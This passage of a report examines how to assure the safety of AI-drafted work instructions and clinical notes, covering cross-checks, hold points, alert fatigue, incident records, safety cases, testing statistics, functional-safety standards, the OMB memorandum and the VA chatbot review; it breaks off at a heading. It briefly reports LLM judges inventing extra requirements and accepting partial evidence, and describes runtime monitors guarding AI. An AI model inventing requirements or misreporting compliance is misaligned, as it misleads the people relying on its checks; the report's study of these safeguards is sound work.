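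Other evidence suggests that models' errors overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well leading models check whether AI systems have met written requirements. On average, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Models sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance, which leads to misses, and sometimes invented extra requirements, which leads to false alarms.

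A low overlap in errors doesn't necessarily mean that two models are independent. If overlap is the number of errors both models made divided by the number at least one made, two independent models that each err 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%. Dependence probably varies a lot with the task, so an agency that relies on two AI checkers should measure it by planting known errors in its own instructions.

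The additional check also has to be accurate enough to be useful. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones, but a majority vote of eleven large and small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A working pressure gauge is more useful than another opinion on the AI's text because it is accurate and its reading does not depend on what the AI wrote.

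### During the work

In a read-back, a worker repeats an instruction aloud and the person who gave it confirms or corrects it. This catches slips in speaking and hearing, such as "valve 14" heard as "valve 40". It doesn't catch a mistake in the instruction itself unless someone who hears it recognizes the error. If the tablet wrongly shows that the crew may go on below 60 °C, an accurate read-back repeats the mistake, but a watch officer who remembers the usual limit could object.

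A hold point can stop an error even when nobody knows its cause. If hot water has come back through the bypass line, the gauge at step 7 shows pressure and the supervisor refuses to sign, whether the AI left out a valve, the manual was out of date or someone misread a label. However, hold points protect only against the hazards their writers anticipated, and an AI that rewrites the procedure could remove the hold point.

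The supervisor's check is also weaker if it relies on the same instructions as the crew's work. Suppose the AI has changed step 7 to accept any pressure below 0.3 bar. If the supervisor reads the crew's tablet, the supervisor and crew will probably both accept a reading of 0.2 bar. The NRC guidance describes this kind of dependence, in which two people's actions rely on the same procedure or instrument readings. According to the guidance, dependence is likely when the two people know and trust each other and the second check doesn't use a form. New information can reduce or remove the dependence, so the supervisor should bring the approved revision and take a separate reading.

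A worksheet in Kelly and Boring's course gives a rough guide to how much one action depends on an earlier one. It rates the second action as completely dependent on the first if the same crew performs it soon afterwards in the same place. If a different crew performs the second action, the dependence is moderate when it follows soon afterwards and low when it comes later. Under the regulator's guidance, analysts should not treat this table as a strict rule.

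Sensors and interlocks depend even less on the wording of an instruction. A sensor measures the actual state of the equipment, and an interlock physically prevents an action until a condition is met. On the pump job, a pressure switch could keep the cover locked until the pressure reached zero, even if the crew had shut the wrong valves or skipped a step. But the switch wouldn't detect scalding water at zero pressure, and it could release the cover too soon if it failed. Similarly, a drug pump with a dose limit can block an excessive dose but can't detect that a doctor never ordered a necessary drug.

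Someone usually still has to interpret what a sensor shows, and small discrepancies are easy to explain away. The THERP handbook describes a technician who sets up the test equipment wrongly and then has to adjust three instruments in a row. It estimates, based on expert judgement, that the technician would adjust all three without suspicion one time in ten if each seemed to need a small change, but only one time in a thousand if the changes were large. These estimates illustrate why 60 °C is a more dangerous mistake than 600 °C, since the smaller error is less likely to raise suspicion.

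### Alert fatigue

Every check that can raise an alarm will sometimes raise a false one. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms after seeing too many that didn't matter. Even a checker with a seemingly low false-alarm rate can cause alert fatigue, because correct instructions usually far outnumber wrong ones.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 instructions and 50 of them lack a necessary step. If the two checkers from Fox and colleagues' study performed as well on these as they did on medical notes, the more sensitive one would flag about 18 of the 50 faulty instructions and 59 of the 950 good ones. Roughly three in four of its alarms would be false. The other checker would raise only about 26 false alarms but would find only 12 of the faulty instructions. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the review would take about 13 hours with the first checker and a little over six with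 the second.

A more sensitive checker could stop fewer errors than a less sensitive one if reviewers start dismissing its alarms without looking at them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient, but a clinician who is used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

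In 1992, at a cancer clinic in Indiana, Pennsylvania, a radioactive source broke off inside a patient during treatment. A radiation monitor in the room went off, but the staff knew it had malfunctioned before, and the treatment console showed that the source was safely stored. Nobody checked the patient with a hand-held meter, and she left the clinic with the source still inside her. The NRC's medical consultant concluded that the radiation had probably contributed to her death, according to Kelly and Boring's course material.

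Designers can reduce alert fatigue by interrupting staff only for serious hazards, as Penda's clinics did with their red, yellow and green marks. The NRC guidance also attributes alert fatigue to alarm limits set too close to normal readings and alarms that don't suit the current operating mode. It warns against using a single button to acknowledge every alarm, because an operator might clear one before recognising it. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but usually means missing more real problems. Collision alerts in air traffic control involve the same trade-off. An organisation needs to know the rates of both false alarms and missed problems before choosing a threshold.

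### After the job

Incident reports can reveal errors that every earlier check missed, including a wrong manual or an unexpected combination of conditions. They work best for sudden, obvious harm, such as a scald, and are much less reliable for counting AI errors.

Wrong instructions can go undetected partly because the people involved may not know that an AI wrote them. If a planner pastes the AI's steps into an ordinary work package, the crew sees a document like any other. An injured worker might report that "the casing was hotter than expected", and an investigator might blame the crew for rushing.

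Even if the crew knows that the AI's instruction was wrong, the reporting form may have no place to record it. If the form offers only "equipment failure", "procedure not followed" and "inadequate training", the crew has to file an AI's wrong limit under one of those categories, where nobody searching for AI incidents will find it. Veterans' hospitals have faced a similar gap in reporting problems with their chatbots.

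Omissions are harder still to count because they often leave no trace. A crew that never received a warning has nothing to report if nobody gets hurt. If a doctor doesn't order a follow-up test because a note left out a sentence, the patient may become ill a year later, and neither patient nor doctor may connect the illness with the omission.

Together, these losses can make a common problem look rare. Suppose AI instructions cause 100 harmful incidents and staff report half of them. If half of those reports come from people who know an AI was involved, and half of those people use a form that can record it, only 12 or 13 of the 100 will appear as AI incidents. These proportions are invented, but under such conditions a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

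A review of 37 operating events, summarised by Kelly and Boring, suggests that bad instructions can go unnoticed until an event occurs. Reviewers counted inadequate procedures 18 times as latent errors (conditions that existed unnoticed before the event) and only once as an active error that triggered it. They also counted ten failures to identify a problem from trends and earlier reports.

Incident reports can also make AI look responsible when the cause is unclear. Gangopadhyay and colleagues mention TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons. After its maker added AI functions, there were reports of wrong instrument positions and patient injuries, but they did not identify AI as the cause. The timing justifies an investigation but doesn't establish whether the AI was at fault.

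Audits of random samples avoid some of these problems because reviewers examine instructions whether or not anything went wrong, so they can find a missing warning before anyone is hurt. But detecting rare errors takes a large sample. If a share *p* of instructions is wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs in 1% of instructions, a reviewer needs to examine about 300 instructions, or about 3,000 if the error occurs in 0.1%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. Some errors, such as the one involving the bypass line, can't be found by reading the text in an office, so some audits have to take place beside the equipment.

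### What a usable record contains

To learn from an incident, investigators have to link it to the instruction the worker saw. The organisation therefore has to keep a record when it issues the instruction and update that record as the work proceeds. Asking the AI the same question again isn't enough, because the answer may vary by chance and the supplier may have changed the model.

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
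|---|---|
| The exact text and pictures shown, with a number that also appears on the work order and incident report | To find out what the crew saw |
| The request, and the facts supplied about the worker, patient or equipment | To tell whether the AI had the right pump and knew about the bypass line |
| The passages used, with document names and revision numbers | To separate an error in the source from an error by the AI |
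| The model version, its settings and its standing instructions | To find other instructions with the same fault |
| The result of every check, any estimate of uncertainty, and any alarm that someone overrode | To see which safeguards failed |
| The person or rule that authorised the text, and any later edits | To establish who had control |
| The crew's actions, the sensor readings and the outcome, with later follow-up where harm may be delayed | To connect the instruction with what happened |

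Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording several of these items for AI systems that act on their own, including the evidence used, the signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action. For AI-drafted safety documents, Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose attaching the assumptions, checks, review status and changes to each statement. Their proposal is untested, but assumptions are worth recording for work instructions too. If the AI had written down the assumption "no bypass around the discharge valve", a reviewer or the crew could have checked it before opening anything.

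The records have to cover uneventful jobs as well as accidents, to recall other faulty instructions and to judge how common the harm is. Ten scalds in 100 jobs would be a reason to withdraw the tool, while ten in 100,000 might be fewer than crews suffered with the paper procedure.

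## What safety assurance requires

Checks and records make a wrong instruction less likely to hurt somebody, but an agency still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to use the tool. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The confidence is justified only if people outside the project can examine the reasons for it, and it doesn't carry over to other uses.

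Safety assurance requires evidence of how serious an AI's errors are, as well as how often it makes them. If an AI gets 999 of 1,000 pump procedures right, the error in the other one could be a spelling mistake or a missing scald warning. Compliance alone doesn't assure safety, because a shipyard can have every written procedure that OSHA requires and still use a revision that leaves out the bypass line. A policy that staff must check every AI answer is evidence of safety only if someone measures whether they do.

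### A safety case for the pump

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers have written such cases for more than fifty years. The case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

The safety case for the pump can be much shorter. Suppose an agency wants to give crews a tablet AI that finds the approved procedure and copies its steps. The main claim is that trained crews can use the tablet to open motor-driven circulating pumps on one class of ship with an acceptably low risk of scalding. Three smaller claims support it.

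| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tablet shows the right steps | The software identifies the pump from its number plate and copies the approved text | 3,000 test requests with no harmful difference from the approved procedure | Revision 4 omits the bypass line, so a perfect copy is wrong on a modified ship |
| If the steps are wrong, something stops the job before the crew loosens a bolt | A pressure switch keeps the cover locked, and the supervisor takes a separate reading | Test records for the switch, and observations of supervisors at work | Water can scald even when the gauge reads zero |
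| Both claims stay true after release | The agency fixes the model version and tests every change | A log of changes, and audits beside the equipment | The supplier could update the model without telling the agency |

Engineers call such objections defeaters, and Yu and colleagues describe two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument to a claim, such as the one about the bypass line. An undercutting defeater is a fact that weakens the support for a claim without proving the claim false, such as the discovery that all 3,000 test requests came from one ship.

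The agency can answer a defeater with more evidence, a narrower claim or a better system. It could trace the pipes on every ship, or limit the claim to ships that an engineer has surveyed since their last refit. It could answer the objection about hot water by adding a temperature sensor to the lock. If a doubt remains, a named official has to accept the risk or refuse to release the tool.

### How much testing can show

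As with audit samples, the probability that *n* independent trials contain no harmful error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of jobs in which the AI makes one. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than the bound, *n* trials would contain no harmful error less than 5% of the time.

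Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and supporting a claim of below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If an expert needed ten minutes to judge each trial, the first test would take 500 hours and the second 50,000, or about 25 years of full-time work. A perfect score on the 100 medical cases that Wu and colleagues built would still be consistent with severe errors in 3% of cases.

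One harmful error in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the harmful error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the agency would then need about 4,700 trials to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. Experts also miss errors. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful ones, 3,000 trials in which they find none support a rate of 1.25 in 1,000 at best.

All this assumes that the trials resemble the jobs the crews will do. Suppose 2% of ships have a bypass line. A random sample of 3,000 jobs would include about 60 on those ships, and 60 trials without an error show only that the error rate there is below about 5%. If the testers worked from a list of standard ships, the sample would include no jobs on ships with a bypass line. The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand slightly reworded requests about one pump provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

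The trials are evidence about one version of the model, with one set of standing instructions and one store of documents. If the supplier updates the model, the trial count, strictly speaking, goes back to zero. The agency could argue that most of the old evidence still applies, but it can't judge from the size of an update how much the answers will change. Newer versions are usually better, but not always, as the cockpit tests showed.

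Workers also change how they use a tool. Suppose the tablet is wrong in 1 job in 100 and crews catch nine in ten of these errors, so 1 job in 1,000 goes ahead on a wrong instruction. After a year of good answers, the crews might catch only half, which would raise the rate to 5 in 1,000 even though the AI hadn't changed. Crews might also start asking the tablet about boilers, which the trials didn't cover.

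### Why ordinary software assurance fits LLMs badly

Testing can't show very low error rates at a reasonable cost, so engineers usually also examine how the software works. They start with requirements, for example that the cover must stay locked while the pressure is above zero. They then link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, a practice called traceability. They also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, to find untested code where faults might remain.

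An LLM has no specific line of code that produces the scald warning. Whether the warning appears depends on billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can't reliably trace a requirement to particular ones. Measuring code coverage doesn't help much, because a single request runs almost all the code, and the next request can run the same code and produce a dangerous answer. Engineers also can't write a requirement that fully defines a correct answer to every possible question about a pump.

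ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety equipment by two international standards bodies, lists similar problems, including the lack of a specification written beforehand, the limits of test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. The report adds that if a model continues to learn in use, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. The text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

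The car industry's main standard for safety electronics, ISO 26262, assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, according to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026). An agency can remove most of the chance variation from an LLM's output by making the model choose the most probable token every time. But the agency would still not know how the model responds to a question with wording nobody has tested.

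Traditional methods work for much of the software around the model. Engineers can specify and test the code that reads the number plate, finds the current revision or compares two texts. TR 5469 similarly treats the code libraries beneath a neural network as ordinary software, even where the network needs other methods.

### Relying less on the model

The most dependable response is to keep the functions that prevent accidents out of the AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a system for ships taking on compressed hydrogen, which can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. If gas leaks into an enclosed space, the AI estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators see the forecast and its margin of uncertainty, so they can act early.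 If the concentration reaches the limit, a conventional controller stops the transfer and shuts the valves, whatever the AI has forecast.

The forecasts' average error was about 1.8 times the sensors' precision. That is a good result, but the data came from a laboratory channel because the researchers knew of no open data from the intended ship compartment. The independent shutdown matters because it would still work if the forecasts were much worse on a real ship.

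The AI may not be fully independent of the safety function, though. TR 5469 classifies AI by its role, and Flehmig and colleagues put theirs at usage level D, for AI that has no impact on the safety function. But their AI is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469's own example of level C, for AI with an indirect impact, is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C therefore seems the better fit, and machine learning at that level must meet additional requirements.

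Another approach is to build a simple monitor around the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one for cars that checks the AI's behaviour against formal specifications and switches to a safe state when it detects a failure. Engineers can verify the monitor, so the safety case can rest on it even if the AI fails without warning. But like the fixed rules that check an instruction's text, a monitor misses any error that nobody thought to specify.

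Restricting the tool's use makes the safety argument and the tests more manageable. For example, the tablet could show steps only after the crew scans the number plate of a pump on an approved list. ISO 8800, a newer standard for AI in cars, takes this approach, according to Embedded Computing Design. Under the standard, developers define the conditions in which the AI should work safely and demonstrate that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. The drawback is that the tool may be unavailable for an unusual machine, which is often when a crew most wants help.

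An agency can also deploy the tool in stages and decide beforehand which errors will halt the rollout. It might begin with 300 jobs on one ship, where an engineer compares each text with the approved procedure before the crew sees it. Any missing warning or wrong limit would halt the trial until the agency found the cause. If such errors occur in 1% of jobs, this rule has a 95% chance of halting the trial. If they occur in 0.1%, the chance is still 26%, so the rule will sometimes delay a fairly good tool.

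The agency has to write the rule before the trial, because managers with a ship to return to sea can easily explain away an error afterwards. It should also record failed attempts, because presenting only a successful one can make a bad tool look safe. If a tool makes errors in 1% of jobs and the agency repeats a 300-job trial ten times, with fixes that don't work, the chance that at least one trial has no errors is about 40%.

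The agency can approve planned changes in advance. A change plan lists the permitted changes, the tests each must pass, the results that would block it and how to restore the old version. The plan might allow new manuals after a text comparison but require 3,000 fresh trials for a new model. The trials need to be fresh because the supplier may have tuned the new model on the earlier ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts plans of this kind for medical devices that use AI. A plan works only if the supplier can't change the model in ways the plan doesn't cover, so the agency needs either a contract that forbids such changes or a copy of the model on its own computers.

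### General standards and their status in October 2026

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment such as interlocks and shutdown systems working correctly. It grades safety functions on four levels. At level 3, a function that acts only occasionally must not fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. Supporting that by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

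The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current. Voting on the first part of a third edition is due to close on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

TR 5469, published in 2024, divides AI into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and the report identified no adequate methods for class III. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I, and class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't list class III. Deep learning models generally fall into class II or III, and an LLM that writes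 free text probably belongs in class III.

TS 22440 is unfinished. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of the first part includes AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The comment period for the third part, a set of worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October, so the new edition of IEC 61508 could appear before the document it relies on for class II.

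TR 5469 and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 offer little help in assuring an AI-written procedure. The IEC 61508 series lists three ways to reduce risk, in order of priority: safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 covers guards and protective devices and expressly offers no method for AI in the other two. The draft third edition allows for a person to be part of a safety system but doesn't cover human factors in detail. A procedure is information for users, so these documents can help an agency assure a protective device such as a pressure switch, but not the procedure a worker reads on a tablet.

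The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is broader and less exact. It is voluntary and has four functions. For the pump, the agency would decide who is responsible for the tool (govern), list the crews and equipment it affects (map), test it (measure), and restrict or withdraw it if the risk is too high (manage). The framework is a useful checklist, but it sets no maximum error rate. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, and *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) still uses that version.

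AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, sets out steps for building a safety case. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. In 2022, York researchers published SACE, a method for an entire autonomous system.

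AMLAS suits a model that an organisation trains itself on labelled examples, such as one that recognises corrosion in photographs. An agency that buys access to an LLM usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't complete AMLAS's data and training stages. It would have to rely on the supplier's evidence or base its safety argument mostly on the safeguards around the model.

### Whether safety cases encourage confirmation bias

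Critics object that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to find reasons to believe it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that writing a safety case is motivated reasoning and risks confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was careless and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

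The usual reply is that a safety case needs a second part, in which people search systematically for defeaters. This is a good answer if the search is serious, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out that an unstructured search can suffer from the same bias and become superficial. Yu and colleagues note that a reviewer who faces hundreds of pages may comment on the presentation instead of the argument. Reviewers also usually know less about the system than its developers do.

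*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each objection, or "defeater", because engineers now describe defeaters inconsistently and often don't document them. Using the cards in two case studies exposed hidden assumptions and gaps in reasoning, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the cards lead to safer systems.

To counter the bias, someone outside the project should look for defeaters, with access to the ship and the authority to delay the release. Doing without a safety case wouldn't remove the bias, because managers would still assume that the ship matches revision 4, and the assumption wouldn't be written down where a critic could find it.

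### LLMs that write or review safety cases

Because safety cases are long and expensive, companies have begun to offer AI to write them. Some vendors claim AI can cut certification effort by 60% to 80%, according to Siddique. A more modest claim, from a presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025), is that LLMs offer a cheap way to analyse arguments written in ordinary language.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) at NASA looked for scientific evidence behind such proposals. According to the headline of an article in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *Much remains to be demonstrated before LLMs can be considered fit*, they concluded that LLMs had not yet been shown to be fit for either task.

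Studies have found mixed results when LLMs do the analyses that feed into a safety case. Siddique cites one in which 64% of an LLM's answers about hazards contained useful information. In another, four leading LLMs produced scenarios for a standard hazard study, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 identified.

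LLMs may be more useful as reviewers. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four models apply them to safety and other assurance cases from healthcare, computing and the car industry. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they also invented problems and made comments too general to use, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are now old. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes work on software to grade the objections that LLMs raise.

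Better models should improve these results, but they won't settle whether a team should let AI write its assurance cases. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) suggests that people sometimes produce a good case because they struggled with it. An engineer who has to argue that the valves isolate the pump may go and look at the pipes, and find a bypass line. If an AI drafts a fluent argument from the drawings, the engineer has less reason to inspect the pipes.

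It therefore seems safer to use an LLM to look for flaws in a safety case than to write one. Siddique describes people finishing their own analysis before asking the AI to find gaps, which in that theory avoids two of the four effects that narrow an engineer's thinking. On the ship, the AI might prompt the engineer to check whether any other pipe feeds the casing. If none does, the engineer has wasted an hour, but a false assurance that none does could leave someone scalded.

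## The federal rule on high-impact AI and the veterans' hospital chatbots

US agencies may ignore NIST's framework, but they must follow memorandum M-25-21, the main federal rule on their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), as the memorandum is titled, contains two orders that can conflict. Agencies must remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI and control the uses that could seriously affect people, which OMB calls high-impact AI.

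An AI use is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant or legally binding effect on one of the areas OMB lists, such as health and safety, critical infrastructure or civil rights. On the pump job, a tablet that gives the crew its steps would qualify, because the crew acts on those steps and a wrong one can scald someone. A tool that writes up the finished job probably wouldn't, unless the next crew relied on the write-up.

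OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in certain fields, including patient diagnosis and treatment, traffic control systems, and the construction or testing of equipment whose failure would be dangerous. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains why in writing to its Chief AI Officer. The presumption is also limited to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, so its reach depends largely on what "principal basis" means.

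### What counts as a principal basis

OMB doesn't define the phrase, but it says AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore can't avoid the label just by pointing out that a clinician decides.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, gave a fuller interpretation in August 2026. According to OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, an output generally isn't a principal basis if an official examines the underlying data independently, weighs the reasoning and then adopts the result. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that the use is high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without looking at the record themselves. OPM was writing about job applicants, so its interpretation doesn't settle any question about patients.

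Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being labelled high-impact. His example, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), is AI that summarises job applicants and makes recommendations about them. OPM generally does not consider this use high-impact.

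Under OPM's reading, whether a tool is high-impact also depends on how carefully people check its output. The same software would be high-impact in a hospital where doctors sign drafts unread, but not in one where they check every line. An agency has to classify the tool before it knows how carefully its doctors will check, and the testing and monitoring that could show this are required only if it classifies the tool as high-impact. In the trial in Pakistan, trained physicians did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong, which is a reason not to assume that doctors will check thoroughly.

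### What the label requires

Once an agency classifies a use as high-impact, it must follow seven minimum practices. The table applies them to an AI tool that drafts notes of medical visits (the hospital examples are invented).

| Practice | What OMB requires | What a hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests that reflect expected real use; an agency that can't inspect the model can query it and study the answers | Compare draft notes with recordings of visits, and count what is missing |
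| Impact assessment | A record of the purpose, data, likely effects and costs, an independent review, a plan for reassessment and the signature of whoever accepts the risk | Have a doctor from outside the project look for gaps |
| Monitoring | Continuing checks for harm and for changes in the AI or its use | Audit a sample of notes every month, and again after a model update |
| Training | Periodic training specific to the tool | Show clinicians which facts the drafts tend to omit |
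| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm | Keep a draft out of the record until a clinician signs it |
| Appeals | Timely human review for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, when appropriate | Let patients challenge an error in their notes |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Put a "report an error" button beside each draft |

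These practices overlap with a safety case but require less evidence. OMB sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, so an agency could satisfy the testing requirement with far fewer than the 3,000 clean trials needed to support a claim of one harmful error in 1,000. The independent reviewer works for the agency, although not on the project, which provides less protection than an outside critic with the authority to delay a release.

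An agency can exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration from the practices if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies the pilot. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to recertify each waiver every year, and the agency has to publish a summary of it.

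The memorandum doesn't cover AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons and intelligence systems. Other military AI can still be covered, but unlike most agencies, the Department of Defense doesn't have to list its individual AI uses in a public inventory. Outsiders will therefore find it much harder to check how the armed forces classify a maintenance chatbot than how a civilian agency classifies a medical one.

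### The 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact uses followed the practices. They had to stop any use that didn't. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. Some had finished, some hadn't, and several didn't reply. The Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration, neither replied nor posted an updated inventory.

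The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said it had complied. It had filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. A completed field shows that VA reported on a practice, but not that the practice works.

Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this in April for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change may have been correct, since a laboratory that uses Copilot for routine office work has little reason to treat it like a medical tool. But reclassification can improve a count of compliant high-impact uses without making any tool safer.

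Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one for a Los Alamos tool that searches documents for lessons learned, even though it didn't classify the tool as high-impact.

M-25-21 appears to be unchanged, since no title on OMB's list of memoranda as of July 9, 2026, indicated an amendment or replacement. A related memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), concerns contracts for LLMs and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It gave agencies until March 2026 to provide staff with a way to report outputs that violate its principles. Staff might use this to report some false medical statements, but it isn't a system for reporting harm to patients.

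### The Inspector General's review of VA's chatbots

VA provides its staff with two general-purpose chatbots for work that may involve patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information with a prompt such as "write a discharge summary" and can copy the answer into the patient's record. VA had signed up more than 95,000 users of VA GPT by early 2026, according to MeriTalk's *VA Reports 367 AI Use Cases in 2025 as Deployments Expand*. That number includes employees who aren't clinicians.

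VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), its independent watchdog, began a national review of these tools on October 14, 2025. It found one problem serious enough to publish before the review was finished. In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of "a potential patient safety risk" in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals, because VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

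VA's Chief AI Officer and the acting director of the National AI Institute, a VA unit with three staff, were running VHA's work on AI through an informal partnership. They had introduced the chatbots for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, the VHA office responsible for preventing harm to patients. The January memorandum contained no recommendations.

The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on June 11. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VHA and VA's technology office. They finished analysing the evidence on February 5, so most of the findings describe VA as it was that winter.

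Two VHA employees had built an app for sharing prompts, which gave the inspectors some evidence of what staff did with the chatbots. It held 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 of them (59%) as clinical. Of the clinical prompts, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. The prompts show that staff wanted to use the chatbots for clinical work, but not how often they did, and VA had no means of measuring clinical use.

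The review also contains no error rate for VA's chatbots. To illustrate the risk, the inspectors cited a 2025 study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues. It found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also omitted 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. Multiplying these figures gives rates of about 0.7% for serious hallucinations and 0.6% for serious omissions. VA's rates could be higher or lower, because its staff write their own prompts and the wording can affect the number of errors.

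### VA's case for leaving the chatbots unlabelled

VA didn't classify either chatbot as high-impact. Its leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines, and that users were responsible for how they used the results. The comparison is partly reasonable, since doctors look things up all the time and no hospital tests every search they might make. A general-purpose chatbot can also answer an unlimited range of requests, most of which have nothing to do with patients.

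VA's hospitals in Maryland made the argument about responsibility in January, when they told WMAR-2 News for its report *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. Clinicians are better placed than most users to spot a bad answer because they have training, a licence to protect and direct knowledge of the patient.

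Delay also means lost working time. MeriTalk reports that VA GPT users said they saved an average of two to three hours a week. If all 95,000 users saved two hours a week, VA would lose about 800,000 working hours for each month of delay. The true figure is surely lower, because some people sign up and never return, and users may overestimate their own savings. But even a tenth of that would be a large loss for hospitals.

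VA's leaders could also cite OMB's instructions, which one leader described to the inspectors as guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". OMB does tell agencies to let people at the lowest appropriate level accept risk, but it means trained and accountable officials, preferably those responsible for the results of the AI use. A nurse who opens a chatbot at the end of a shift hasn't assessed the tool's risks on VA's behalf and doesn't have the data to do so.

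### The Inspector General's answer

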